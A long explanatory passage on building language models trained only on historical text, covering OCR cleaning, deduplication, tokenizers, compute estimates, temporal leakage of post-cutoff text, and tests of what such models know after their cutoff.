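Rules like these also remove text that belongs in the book. *The American ready reckoner* has a multiplication table on almost every page, and it lost nearly nine numbers per page because they were mistaken for page numbers. Kocur dropped longer lines in which fewer than 55% of the words were alphabetic. That removed 12% of the text but 52% of the digits, so the Polish models were trained on far fewer prices, tables and dates than the newspapers contained.

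The next step is deduplication, the removal of repeated text. Repeated text wastes training time and encourages a model to memorise, and reprints make it a particular problem for old books. Lowry-Duda and colleagues gave each paragraph a 128-bit fingerprint, calculated so that similar paragraphs get similar fingerprints, and counted two paragraphs as duplicates if their fingerprints differed by at most five bits. By this test, 8.1% of English paragraphs are duplicates. The researchers marked these and left them in place so that users could decide what to do with them, but deleted about 40,000 copies of a library notice about a fine of five cents a day.

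Kocur compared whole documents and found that duplicates made up only 0.2% of the Polish text. That figure is a minimum, since two editions with different spelling can share few exact phrases. Constantin tried similar methods, found them too slow for a home computer, and instead removed only texts that were identical apart from spacing and capital letters. This check misses a duplicate if even one letter was misread in one copy.

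Developers can also discard text that the OCR software read badly. Luo and colleagues kept only Harvard books with quality scores above 92, compared with a collection average of about 88. The date limit, this threshold and other cleaning left roughly half of the collection's English text, although this estimate compares token counts made in different ways. Lowry-Duda and colleagues offer another filter based on surprisal, a measure of how improbable each paragraph is under Qwen3-0.6B, a small modern model. Garbled text gets a high surprisal, but they warn that mathematics and rare languages do too. Old-fashioned wording probably does as well, so a strict threshold could remove some of the writing most useful for training a vintage model.

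A corpus with a good average quality can still contain badly damaged passages. Kocur drew twenty short passages from the cleaned Polish corpus and tried to correct them by hand. In eleven of them, only 0.68% of characters were wrong. The other nine could not be corrected, mostly because the software had mixed up the page layout, for example by alternating lines from neighbouring columns. Each line looks fine by itself, so a filter that checks lines one at a time can't catch this. The sample is small, and Kocur had to guess the correct text from context without the page images.

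### What poor transcription costs

*An Assessment of the Impact of OCR Noise on Language Models* (Todorov and Colavizza, 2022) compared language models trained on OCR text with models trained on clean text in Dutch, English, French and German. As OCR quality fell, the OCR-trained models diverged further from those trained on clean text.

Levine and colleagues tried to measure how much OCR errors hinder training. In their example, an OCR copy of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* has "e^merald ^reen" in place of "emerald green". A model trained on such text sees the real words less often, and part of its training goes to predicting stray symbols. In controlled experiments, they trained models on different transcriptions of the same pre-1931 texts and averaged the results over 63 evaluations. Raw OCR text gave 30% of the "learning efficiency" of human transcription. Cleaning the OCR text with regular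 expressions (search patterns used to find and replace common errors) raised this to 68%.

"Learning efficiency" could be a ratio of scores, so that with equal compute the raw-OCR model scores 30% as high. It could also be a ratio of compute, so that the raw-OCR model needs $1/0.30\approx3.3$ times as much compute to get the same score. Suppose the model trained on human transcription gets 50% on four-option questions, where guessing gets 25%.

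- If the figure is a ratio of scores above chance, the raw-OCR model gets $25+0.30\times25=32.5\%$. The ratio can hardly be one of plain accuracy, since 30% of 50% is only 15%, which is worse than guessing.
- If it is a ratio of compute, and accuracy rises by five points for each tenfold increase in compute, the raw-OCR model gets $50-5\log_{10}3.3\approx47.4\%$.

Levine and colleagues write of performance "for a given amount of compute", which fits a ratio of scores, but the label on their chart fits a ratio of compute. They don't give the size of the models, the amount of text, the names of the evaluations or a margin of error. The experiment is good evidence that bad OCR makes training much less effective, but we can't use it to estimate how much better talkie-1930 would be with perfect transcriptions.

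### Why better OCR can be worse

Modern language models that read images are often more accurate than conventional OCR. *Multimodal LLMs for OCR, OCR Post-Correction, and Named Entity Recognition* (Greif, 2025) tested several on German city directories from 1754 to 1870, and the best clearly outperformed conventional software. When such models corrected existing OCR text, they consistently got more than 99% of characters right.

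The difficulty is that these models write a transcription in the same way as any other text, one token at a time. The probability of each token is

$$P(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1},\text{image}),$$

so it depends on both the page and the words so far. Where the print is clear, the image largely settles the choice. Where it is faded or torn, the model has to rely on what usually comes next, which it learned mostly from modern text. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026), a study of historical Uruguayan documents, argues that accuracy tests can miss this because many of them use clean, modern documents, on which guessing from context works well.

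Levine and colleagues found that image-reading models tended to insert modern facts when transcribing old print. For example, a model might transcribe "the Great War" in a smudged 1925 newspaper as "the First World War". This mistake hardly changes the page's error rate, and no cleaning rule will catch it, but a vintage model could learn from it that there was a second world war. Conventional OCR produces more garbled text, but its errors don't add information about later events.

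Guessing can also make a text look too old. *Quid est VERITAS?* (2026) cites a test of twelve models on eighteenth-century Russian texts that found "over-historicisation". Levine and colleagues are developing a "vintage" OCR system and plan to use it to transcribe the whole corpus again for talkie's next version. Luo and colleagues used the libraries' existing OCR text, because transcribing such varied documents from images is still difficult at scale.

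### Building a period tokenizer

Once the text is ready, developers build a tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Kocur used byte-pair encoding, as did Luo and colleagues. This method starts with single bytes, finds the adjacent pair that occurs most often, adds that pair to the vocabulary as a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. Common words end up as single tokens, while rare words remain split into several.

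A larger vocabulary encodes text in fewer tokens but uses more parameters. Kocur chose a vocabulary of 8,000 entries, with which each token covered an average of 3.34 bytes of Polish text. With 32,000 entries, the average was 4.21 bytes, which would have cut the corpus from 6.75 billion tokens to 5.36 billion. But a model needs a separate set of parameters for each entry, and these would have taken up 30% of the smallest Polish model instead of 10%.

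A tokenizer trained on period text also encodes that text in fewer tokens. A modern Polish tokenizer with 32,000 entries averaged 3.69 bytes per token on the same historical text, about 12% less than the period tokenizer of that size.

### Training when the text runs out

The supply of old text is finite, whereas people are still writing modern text. Kocur searched the Internet Archive, found about 358,000 Polish items from 1800 to 1918, and kept downloading until none were left to fetch. More Polish text from this period can come only from other libraries or new scans.

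The usual response is to train on the same text again. TypewriterLM made 2.59 passes over its text, for a total of about 140 billion tokens. Kocur measured the effect of a second pass by comparing versions of each of the three Polish models saved after one pass and after two. The second pass lowered surprisal on unseen text by 0.04 to 0.05 bits per byte. That figure includes the gain from the final stage of training, when parameter adjustments shrink. Moving to the next larger model lowered surprisal by 0.08 to 0.10 bits per byte.

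A larger model takes longer to train on each pass, but it still did better with similar training time. The 107-million-parameter model reached 1.29 bits per byte after one pass, which took about 17 hours. The 47-million-parameter model reached only 1.33 after two passes in 18 hours. Kocur trained each model only once, so the variation between runs is unknown. The largest model also showed the widest gap between repeated and unseen text, a sign that it was memorising more. Further passes will probably help less and less.

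### How much compute the models used

A common estimate of the compute needed for training is

$$C\approx 6ND,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens processed, counting repeats. Each parameter takes part in about two arithmetic operations per token when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when the training algorithm works out how to adjust it. This gives

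$$\text{talkie-1930: } 6\times(13\times10^{9})\times(260\times10^{9})\approx 2\times10^{22},$$

$$\text{TypewriterLM: } 6\times(7.24\times10^{9})\times(140\times10^{9})\approx 6\times10^{21}.$$

The talkie figure assumes that the model was trained on each token once. On that assumption, talkie-1930 used about three times as much compute as TypewriterLM. Without repetition, TypewriterLM would have used only about $2.4\times10^{21}$ operations.

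If Levine and colleagues collect a trillion tokens, they would have enough to train a model with 50 billion parameters at 20 tokens per parameter. Training it would take about $3\times10^{23}$ operations, or 15 times as many as talkie-1930. Kocur paid about $67 for the roughly $2.8\times10^{19}$ operations used to train the largest Polish model. At that rate, the bigger run would cost about $700,000. This is only a rough estimate because large models need different hardware, but it is far below the $200 million that Evans had in mind for a state-of-the-art model.

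Finding a trillion tokens may be harder than paying for the training. A trillion tokens is more than nine times the English text in the Harvard collection. Levine and colleagues don't say how much of the text would remain after deduplication and quality filtering. They also want to add other languages, which would enlarge the corpus but improve a model's English less than adding English text would.

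Evans suggests paraphrasing old documents, which would give a model new wording to train on. But faithful paraphrases contain no new facts, so at best they improve on repeating the original text. To keep out later knowledge, he suggests having a weaker vintage model write the paraphrases, but the stronger model would then learn the weaker model's mistakes.

His other suggestion, training in date order and forking the run at each cutoff, saves compute but adds no text. Evans warned that the models might be slightly worse, because the text changes as training goes on.

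Constantin discovered a related problem by accident when a small trial model processed its training files in alphabetical order. The clean books came first, and the model grew steadily worse once training reached a badly transcribed collection of London texts. Training in date order could cause the same problem wherever print or scan quality changes from one decade to the next.

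## How later information enters the training text

Developers use a document's date to decide whether a model may train on it and where it goes in the training order. They take most dates from library catalogues. Cataloguers recorded these to help readers find books, so the dates don't always show when the text was written.

### What counts as leakage

*Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) gives a formal rule for models with a cutoff. For a cutoff $\tau$, the permitted pretraining text is

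$$T(\tau)=\{\sigma:\operatorname{date}(\sigma)\le\tau\},$$

where $\sigma$ is a piece of text. Post-training text has to meet a separate rule of the same form. The aim, which the paper takes from Ludwig and colleagues, is to make the text used for testing a model statistically independent of the text used for training it.

The rule is exact, but developers can't observe $\operatorname{date}(\sigma)$ for every passage $\sigma$. They usually have only one catalogue date, $\hat d(D)$, for each document $D$. Temporal leakage in pretraining text occurs when developers include a document because $\hat d(D)\le\tau$, but it contains a passage written or altered after $\tau$, so $\operatorname{date}(\sigma)>\tau$.

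A passage is leakage if writing it required knowledge from after the model's cutoff, whatever year the passage is about. Among the Polish texts for Wieszcz-XIX, Kocur found a 1908 loan with repayments running to 1968 and a humorous story of 1905 set in 1953. Neither is leakage, since neither required later knowledge. A history of Napoleon's wars written in 1950 would be leakage in a model with a 1913 cutoff, even if it never mentioned the twentieth century, because its author knew which consequences of those wars turned out to be important.

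### How later text gets past a date filter

Sometimes the catalogue date is wrong for the whole document. Kocur checked 3,978 documents that had reached the Internet Archive from outside the Polish digital libraries. Thirteen were scans from the Archive's lending collections, which hold modern editions still in copyright. None of the thirteen could be identified from the date field.

vintermann and DGoettlich (2025) discussed this danger on the forum Hacker News. The former, a reader, had run into serious dating errors in Google Books. Göttlich, one of the makers of Ranke-4B, replied that his team drops documents whose source is doubtful about the date, and takes the latest date when there are several candidates. This is a sensible precaution, but it can't help when the only available date is wrong. Some collections barely have dates to begin with. Momen, Schaaf and Mehler, in *Filling the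 Temporal Void*, describe Project Gutenberg as lacking accurate ones, and test language models as a way to recover the missing years from the web, Wikipedia, a library database and the books themselves.

Later text can also enter through a correctly dated work if the volume includes a later editor's preface or footnotes. Liu describes a small Chinese model whose maker meant to use only texts from before 1424 but later found that 19% of the documents contained editorial material from the eighteenth century.

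Libraries and scanning companies add their own text to old documents. Luo and colleagues removed ownership stamps such as "Harvard College Library", donors' names, catalogue numbers and web addresses from the training text of TypewriterLM. They report that TimeCapsuleLLM, trained on London texts that end in 1875, still produces the phrase "Digitized by Google". Such notices teach a model almost nothing about later history, but they spoil the period style. They are also a poor reason to discard a document. In the final Polish corpus, 3,021 documents contain "http", mostly because digital libraries put watermarks on genuine old pages.

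Journals and other serials cause more serious leaks. The catalogue date is normally the year of printing for a single book, but for a serial it may be the year the series began, so a filter that relies on it can admit every later volume. Luo and colleagues traced two answers from TypewriterLM, a model with a 1913 cutoff, to this error.

When asked when the Republic of Czecho-Slovakia was founded, the model answered 27 November 1918. The researchers found a passage about the new republic in *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a series that began in 1882. The passage gives the date as 18 October, and the actual date was 28 October, so the model got only the year right. The researchers call the passage a "potential source", and other late volumes may also have contributed.

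The second answer came from an earlier version of the model. The question stated that a Civil Rights Act had abolished segregation in the USA, and the model supplied the year, 1964. The training text included a matching passage from the *Journal of the House of Representatives*, a series that began in 1789. That passage also mentions the Voting Rights Act of 1965, so the volume is more than half a century too late for the corpus. The newer version of TypewriterLM did not reproduce the answer exactly. Another version of the model correctly dated the International Labour Organization to 1919, and Luo and colleagues have not found the source of that date. Serials are therefore a confirmed source of leakage in this corpus, but perhaps not the only one.

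### Searching the text for anachronisms

Since dates are unreliable, developers also look for words that could not have appeared before the cutoff. Kocur built a filter of this kind and published its rules. Choosing the words took care, because many that seemed modern turned out to be old. The surname "Stalin" appeared in the press in 1914, and the Polish words for tank, airfield and aeroplane were in use by 1918. Political agitators wrote of a "Polish People's Republic" in 1905, decades before a state of that name existed.

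The filter combines clues of different strength:

- A strong marker, such as *hitler*, *gestapo* or an ISBN, is enough to exclude a document.
- A less reliable word, such as *internet* or *komputer*, excludes a document only if at least half of the relevant word endings have the newer *-cja* spelling.
- Two phrases giving a year after 1918 exclude a document if at least 80% of those endings have the newer spelling. With three such phrases, 20% is enough.

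Newer spelling alone is never enough to exclude a document, because some newspapers used the newer endings well before 1918. A late year in the text also needs supporting evidence, because it may be an OCR error. For example, the OCR text of an old encyclopedia has 1989 where the printed page has 1289.

In total, Kocur excluded 3,733 documents, or 2.47% of the text, including 418 duplicates. The number of documents containing "hitler" fell from 331 to zero. Kocur then read documents that had nearly been excluded and found one more leak, a pamphlet on negotiations held in the spring of 1920. It had two late dates, but only 68% of its endings were in the newer spelling. Late dates were harder to find because an earlier step, which removed lines with few alphabetic words, had deleted 47% of the four-digit numbers between 1919 and 2029.

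For talkie-1930, Levine and colleagues used a document-level n-gram classifier. An n-gram is a sequence of $n$ consecutive words, so "Second World War" is a 3-gram. They haven't published the formula, but a standard version works as follows. The developer collects texts known to come from before and after the cutoff, then gives each n-gram $g$ a weight

$$w_g=\log\frac{P(g\mid\text{late text})}{P(g\mid\text{early text})}.$$

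The weight is positive if the n-gram is more common in late text. A document with $N$ n-grams gets the average weight

$$s(D)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_{g_i},$$

and the developer discards it if the score is above a threshold. This method can pick up thousands of weak clues, such as changing turns of phrase, that nobody would think to put on a list of markers.

The drawback is that the score covers the whole document. Suppose that prose from the 1920s averages $-0.1$, prose from the 1960s averages $+0.5$, and the threshold is zero. A 1925 book in which a 1960s introduction makes up 1% of the text would score

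$$0.99\times(-0.1)+0.01\times0.5=-0.094,$$

and would pass easily. A threshold low enough to catch it would also discard a great many genuine books. Scoring each paragraph separately would isolate the introduction, but a paragraph has so few n-grams that the classifier would make more mistakes.

Later text got into talkie's training data. Levine and colleagues asked the model who was president of the United States in 1936 and what important laws he had signed. It named Franklin Roosevelt and listed the National Recovery Act, the Agricultural Adjustment Act and the Emergency Banking Act. It dated two of these laws to 1935, though Congress passed both in 1933. The model might conceivably have guessed Roosevelt's name, since he was already governor of New York in 1930, but it still couldn't have guessed the names of three New Deal laws.

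Levine and colleagues attribute this knowledge to an earlier, 7-billion-parameter version of talkie, although their caption to the exchange names the released 13-billion-parameter model. They also say the released model can give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany, so some of its training text must come from about 15 years or more after the cutoff. They blame imperfect filtering but don't identify the documents, so nobody outside the team can tell whether the leak came from wrong dates, serials or introductions added later. They are working on more advanced classifiers.

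### Dating books without dates

Filtering by date was harder for Lüshi-1840 because Liu's sources had no publication dates. Liu used two open collections of Classical Chinese, Daizhige and Kanripo, which arrange books by subject and list at most a dynasty for each. Style is also a poor guide to date, because the written language changed so slowly that a preface from 1890 looks much like one from 1790.

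Liu's first corpus used a common shortcut. A program assigned each book to the first dynasty named in its opening lines, then kept books up to the target dynasty. It assigned the *Collected Works of Liang Qichao*, who died in 1929, to the Liang dynasty (502 to 557) because of his surname. It also wrongly matched a character in another person's name to the Yuan dynasty.

Only about 1.5% of the resulting corpus came from the Qing dynasty, which began in 1644, so the two centuries before the cutoff were nearly absent. The corpus also contained later text. A search for eight late markers flagged 327 of the 11,980 training files, and 22 of these had so many markers that they were probably late works throughout. Liu noticed the later text when the model, given the Qing reign names in order up to the one current in 1840, began to write the next one.

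The repair started again from 14,934 books and had five steps:

1. Keep the main Buddhist and Daoist canons, 5,291 books in all, without dating the books individually. Liu calls this the weakest step, because one of the canons is a Japanese edition of 1924 to 1934 that includes editors' additions.
2. Classify the other 9,643 books. Claude Sonnet 5.5 saw each book's title, subject category, length and first 160 characters, and labelled it as written before 1840, written later, a modern critical edition, or impossible to date. Liu dropped the last three groups, which contained 164, 245 and 825 books.
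3. Drop any accepted book with at least five late reign names or three citations of modern scholars, or from which step 4 would delete a thousand or more paragraphs. This removed 50 books.
4. Delete single paragraphs that contain reign names from 1851 onwards, Western-style years, publishers' names, modern scholars' names or the stock phrases of modern editors. This removed 2.1 million characters from 797 books.
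5. Remove a book if at least 70% of a sample of its clauses also occur in a larger book. This removed 1,388 duplicates.

The final corpus has 12,262 books and 1.28 billion characters. Using a modern model in step 2 was reasonable, since knowledge of later history helps with dating books and only the model's labels affected the corpus. For six of the 33 batches, however, the model labeled books by category rather than individually.

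### Why the second audit found more

Liu first checked the new training file for the markers that the cleaning rules had used. The table gives some of the counts.

| Marker | Meaning | First corpus | Repaired corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guangxu | reign, 1875–1908 | 2,633 | 0 |
| Li Hongzhang | statesman, died 1901 | 707 | 0 |
| Yu Yue | scholar, died 1907 | 331 | 8 |
| "publishing house" | modern imprint | 268 | 0 |
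| Tongzhi | reign, 1862–1874 | 2,798 | 2,317 |

The characters for Tongzhi also form an ordinary phrase, and the remaining cases that Liu inspected were unrelated to the reign. The eight mentions of Yu Yue are real leaks from modern editors' notes.

These counts mostly confirm that the cleaning program ran. The program deletes late passages that contain a marker on its list and leaves late passages that don't. Searching the remaining text for the same markers therefore finds nothing, however many late passages are left. The zero for "hitler" in the Polish corpus has the same limitation, and Kocur acknowledges that late text without modern vocabulary or dates would pass.

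A search for a different set of markers, $H$, can find the passages in $(L\setminus M)\cap H$. When Liu tried this, several kinds of late text turned up:

- The cleaning list began with the reign that started in 1851, so it missed 14 dates from 1841 to 1850, in 11 books.
- Traditional Chinese dates often name only a year's place in a repeating 60-year cycle. Closing notes written in 1914 and 1921 had passed because the cleaning rules looked for reign names.
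- One medical classic still had 2,741 notes by its editor of 1924, and 38 books had circled footnote markers.
- A search for Japanese era names produced 44 matches. Of these, 29 were misreadings or Chinese eras with the same name, but 15 were prefaces and closing notes from 1841 to 1928.
- At least four whole books appeared to be later than 1840. One mentions the Taiping war, which began around 1850, while for others the evidence is only a printing date or the compiler's year of birth.

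The four books make up 0.05% of the corpus. Liu has no total for the other kinds of late text, and a third set of markers would probably find more. Checking a random sample of books by hand could give an estimate of the overall error rate. Liu checked 150 accepted books and found one probable error and one doubtful case, but this result can't serve as that estimate, because Liu chose 90 of the books from the riskiest groups and then changed the rules in response to the check. The released model was trained on all of this late text, and Liu's tests of the model did not reveal it.

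### Can leakage ever be zero?

The late translations accidentally included in the Polish corpus make up only 0.04% of it, but the same share of a corpus the size of talkie's would be about 100 million tokens, or a thousand books of 100,000 tokens each. Kocur puts the upper limit for later text from the library that supplied these translations at 0.38%. That figure counts every translation whose translator lived past 1918 and every untranslated work whose author did.

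Some later information also has no name or date to search for. Luo and colleagues warn that their model may have absorbed social values from after 1913, which researchers could detect only by prompting the model for particular answers and judging them.

A stricter cutoff also leaves gaps in the training text. Court officials compiled the chronicles of the Daoguang reign (1821–1850) only in 1856, so Liu's rule excludes them. Lüshi-1840 therefore has thin coverage of the two decades before its cutoff, including events that people knew about at the time.

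If developers removed every late word, the "shadow of the future" that Evans described would remain, because later generations chose which old texts to keep and scan. Suppose that $P_{\text{written}}(x)$ is the share of a period's writing that expresses a view $x$, and $k(x)$ is the chance that such writing survives and somebody digitises it. Then

$$P_{\text{corpus}}(x)\propto P_{\text{written}}(x)\,k(x).$$

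For example, suppose scientists in 1850 wrote a thousand letters supporting each of two rival theories. One theory later proved correct, and archives kept 80% of the letters supporting it but only 20% of those supporting its rival. The corpus then has 800 letters for the correct theory and 200 for the other. A model trained on it would treat the correct theory as four times as popular as its rival, although every letter is genuine and correctly dated.

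This kind of selection damages forecasting research because the balance of surviving text gives clues about what happened next. Similarly, a financial model trained on old share prices only from companies that are still large today would learn from genuine prices that companies almost never fail. Selection also distorts tests of invention. If archives over-represent the forerunners of a famous discovery, a model may reach the discovery more easily than a reader of the time could have, and the discovery will look less original than it was. Studies of public opinion are distorted for a similar reason.

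Which books survived matters much less for research on learning unfamiliar tasks. When Levine and colleagues test whether talkie can write computer programs from a few examples, the selection of surviving books from the 1920s makes no difference, because none of them describes the programming language Python. Comparing two forecasting methods on the same vintage model carries an intermediate risk. The hints in the corpus are the same for both methods, but one method may make better use of them.

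Developers can reduce selection by using records that institutions kept as complete series, such as patents and parliamentary debates, instead of works that somebody later judged worth saving. Trying to prevent leakage can increase selection. Liu dropped the 825 books that nobody could date, which biased the corpus against poorly documented genres.

Modern editors also affect the form of the text. In Liu's corpus, automatic conversion from simplified characters replaced the character for "says" with the one for "cloud" about 14,000 times after the titles of classics and similar words. Modern punctuation can also change the meaning, because a full stop can decide between two readings of a Classical Chinese sentence. That makes the corpus risky for studying how readers before 1840 understood a disputed passage, but it should matter little for testing whether a model can anticipate a war or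 learn a new task.

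## Testing whether a model knows anything after its cutoff

Searching the training text finds only the post-cutoff passages that someone thought to look for. Developers therefore also test the finished model, either by measuring the probability it assigns to descriptions of later events or by asking it about those events. Either test can show that the training data included later text, but a good result doesn't prove that it didn't.

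### Bits per byte

The first kind of test uses surprisal. A longer text has a higher total surprisal, and models cut text into different tokens, so researchers divide the total by the length of the text in bytes. An English letter, space or punctuation mark normally takes one byte. Luo and colleagues use the formula

$$\text{bits per byte}=\frac{-\ln P(\text{text})}{\ln 2\times\text{number of bytes}}.$$

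The numerator is the negative log-likelihood, the sum of every token's surprisal. It is in nats, the unit for natural logarithms, and dividing by $\ln 2\approx0.693$ converts it to bits.

For example, "Civil Rights Act abolishes segregation in the USA." is 50 bytes long. If a model's total for this sentence is 45 nats, its score is

$$\frac{45}{0.693\times50}\approx1.30\text{ bits per byte}.$$

A model with a total of 55 nats would score 1.59. This small difference in score means that the second model gives the sentence a probability about 22,000 ($e^{10}$) times lower.

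A high score can mean that the fact was not in the model's training data, but it can also come from a rare name, a modern phrase or a spelling that seldom appeared there.

### From news articles to single events

*Mind the Gap* (Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues, 2021) measured how quickly language models go out of date by comparing two models with the same architecture on articles from 2018 and 2019. The first model's training text ended in September 2017. The control's training text was the same size but included some from 2018 and 2019.

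The measure was perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the average surprisal per word in bits. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. The out-of-date model's perplexity was 6% higher than the control's on one news collection, 8% higher on scientific abstracts and 16% higher on a larger news collection. The gap was wider for test articles published later.

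The researchers needed the control because perplexity also changes for reasons unrelated to the cutoff. For example, some months had longer articles, which raised perplexity.

The gap widened fastest for proper nouns and numbers. For words that had recently become common, such as "Novichok", the model's perplexity was about 695 at the first appearance in an article. It was 76 at the second if the first was still in the text the model could draw on, because the model could then copy the word. A one-sentence description of an event contains mostly first appearances, so a single unfamiliar name can greatly raise the description's score.

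*Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) uses perplexity to measure how well a model predicts successive monthly versions of Wikipedia articles, and infers the model's effective cutoff from the results. The effective cutoff can differ from the one the developer reports.

The version for single historical events is more recent. Luo and colleagues trace it to ideas in Duderstadt and Helm's *A Model of the Language Process* (2026), while Levine and colleagues credit work on "temporal language models" by Calcifer Computing.

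### The New York Times test

Levine and colleagues measured talkie-1930's surprisal on nearly 5,000 short event descriptions from the *New York Times* feature "On This Day" and averaged it by the decade of the event. Surprisal rose after the 1930 cutoff, most noticeably for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

A model with a working cutoff should produce a curve like this. But events of the 1960s also involve satellites and television, so descriptions of them contain unfamiliar words as well as unfamiliar facts. The late rise is also hard to interpret, because Talkie's leaked knowledge of the Second World War may have made the 1940s easier to predict, or events soon after 1930 may have resembled earlier ones.

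The announcement describes a curve only for talkie. Without one for its modern twin, we can't tell how much of the rise comes from descriptions that would be harder for any model. Levine and colleagues call the test an early attempt, and they mainly wanted to know how well talkie anticipates the future.

### History-Event

Luo and colleagues built a larger test around TypewriterLM and ran it on several vintage models. Their benchmark, History-Event, contains 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025, taken from Wikipedia's timelines of the eighteenth to twenty-first centuries. In the surprisal test, each prompt starts with a question about what the model thinks of an event, followed by the event's description and year. Only those last two parts count towards the score.

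The researchers plotted the average for each decade for three vintage models and one modern model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The vintage models' curves begin to rise around their cutoffs and stay higher afterwards. Llama's curve is roughly flat and falls slightly for recent periods, probably because it trained on more text about them. Later descriptions are therefore unlikely to be harder for every model.

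Some of the rise comes shortly before the cutoff. One likely reason is that people keep writing about an event for decades, so training data that stops at 1913 contains far less about 1910 than about 1880.

Luo and colleagues also give averages for events before and after each model's own cutoff, in bits per byte.

| Model | Before cutoff | After cutoff | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie-1930, base | 1.138 | 1.605 | 1.41 |
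| TypewriterLM, base | 1.235 | 1.604 | 1.30 |
| TypewriterLM, post-trained on 1,030 examples | 1.958 | 2.540 | 1.30 |
| GPT-1900, base | 1.455 | 2.038 | 1.40 |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1.650 | 1.960 | 1.19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.855 | 1.214 | 1.42 |

These ratios are a poor basis for ranking the models. Llama has the highest ratio, but it uses only 38 events from after the model's cutoff in 2023. The events are also split at different years for different models, so each ratio compares different sets of events.

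TimeCapsuleLLM predicts events before its cutoff poorly, which leaves less room for its surprisal to rise on later events. Its low ratio therefore doesn't necessarily mean that more later text leaked into it. Raw surprisal is no better a guide to what a model knows. Post-training on 1,030 examples raised TypewriterLM's surprisal on events before 1913 by more than half, while the ratio stayed at 1.30.

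### Asking about the events

Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the curves can't rule out leakage, so they also questioned the models directly. For each question, they described an event and asked the model to name it and give the year it took place.

The researchers first removed 196 events whose descriptions contained a year, which left 2,148. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, a small modern model from Google, answered questions about the remaining events, and the researchers kept the 1,744 that it dated correctly and showed some knowledge of. The final list therefore favours events that a modern model can answer questions about.

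Gemini then graded the vintage models' answers by two standards. Under strict scoring, an answer must give the right year and at least one correct, specific detail not in the question. Relaxed scoring requires only the detail. The table shows the percentage of events each model recalled.

| Model | Before cutoff, strict | Before cutoff, relaxed | After cutoff, strict | After cutoff, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
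| talkie-1930, base | 2.9 | 8.8 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| talkie-1930, conversational | 34.5 | 53.3 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| TypewriterLM, base | 0.9 | 6.1 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| TypewriterLM, post-trained on 1,030 examples | 3.6 | 20.5 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| TypewriterLM, post-trained on 287,860 examples | 6.2 | 20.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| GPT-1900, conversational | 5.6 | 13.5 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

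Talkie's strict score rises from 2.9% in the base version to 34.5% in the conversational version. The base model's training data presumably covered most of the extra events, but the model did not produce the information when asked. A recall test therefore measures both how well a model answers questions and what its training data contained.

The relaxed score of 0.9% corresponds to about nine of talkie's 1,025 post-cutoff events. Some of these may not be leaks. For example, the Empire State Building opened in 1931 but was already under construction in 1930, so a model with a clean 1930 cutoff could correctly describe it when asked about its opening. Strict scoring excludes most answers of this kind, but it also excludes leaked knowledge if the answer gives the wrong year.

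A correct answer about an event before the cutoff can also be misleading, because the model may have learned about the event from a later book that leaked into its training text, as Luo and colleagues point out.

### How much leakage a score of zero allows

Conversational talkie recalled none of the 1,025 later events under strict scoring. If its true recall rate for such events is $p$, the chance of seeing no correct answers is $(1-p)^{1025}$. The highest rate that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time satisfies

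$$(1-p)^{1025}=0.05,\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/1025}\approx0.0029.$$

The true rate could therefore be as high as about 0.3%. This estimate assumes that the events are independent and typical of the later events one might ask about, which is only roughly true of a list chosen with Gemini's help.

The limit applies to recall, and leakage can be much more widespread than recall. Suppose leaked text covers a share $c$ of later events, and the model recalls a share $q$ of the events that its training text covers. It will then recall a share $qc$ of later events, so the test tells us only that

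$$c\le\frac{p}{q}.$$

For conversational talkie, we can estimate $q$ from its strict recall of events before the cutoff, which is 34.5%. This puts the limit on leakage at about $0.0029/0.345=0.8\%$ of later events. The TypewriterLM base model also had no strict hits on 1,168 later events, but it recalls only 0.9% of earlier ones. Leaked text could cover nearly 30% of later events and the model would still have a reasonable chance of scoring zero. For Mr. Chatterbox, the calculated limit is above 100%, so its score of zero gives no information about leakage. TimeCapsuleLLM answered no questions about earlier events correctly under strict scoring, so the test can't rule out leakage for that model either.

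Even these limits are probably too low. They are calculated as if a model recalls leaked events as easily as earlier ones, but a leaked event may appear in only one stray volume, while hundreds of books describe the Battle of Waterloo.

Talkie shows that a model can score zero despite known leakage, such as talkie's knowledge of the Second World War. In an earlier run by Luo and colleagues, the conversational version of talkie also correctly dated the start of the New Deal to 1933, then described an apparently invented bill to set up a "national economic council".

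### Relative surprisal

Liu's test of Lüshi-1840 addresses some of the problems of raw surprisal. It mainly uses the *Draft History of Qing* (*Qingshi gao*), which scholars compiled between 1914 and 1927. The work's annals describe events year by year from 1645 to 1911, so they cover both sides of the 1840 cutoff in similar prose.

The work is not in the training corpus, but many of the court records it is based on are. The test therefore measures how much of the record for each year the model was trained on.

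Even in this fairly uniform text, the later entries are harder to predict. Yi-1.5-9B, a modern model, has about 10% higher surprisal for 1841–1911 than for 1736–1820. Lüshi-1840's surprisal is about 50% higher. To separate the effect of the cutoff from the difficulty of the text, Liu divides the surprisal of the model $M$ by that of a modern reference model $R$ on the same set of paragraphs $S$:

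$$r_M(S)=\frac{h_M(S)}{h_R(S)},$$

where $h$ is the average in bits per character. Liu then compares this figure for events after 1840 with the figure for events up to 1820. With Qwen2.5-7B as the reference, the result is

$$\frac{r_M(\text{after 1840})}{r_M(\text{up to 1820})}=\frac{1.326}{0.958}\approx1.38.$$

Lüshi-1840 predicts text from before 1820 slightly better than a modern model about seven times its size, but it predicts text from after 1840 about a third worse. The 95% interval for the ratio is 1.33 to 1.44, and four other modern reference models give almost the same value. When Liu replaces Lüshi-1840 with modern general-purpose models, the ratio is between 0.99 and 1.01.

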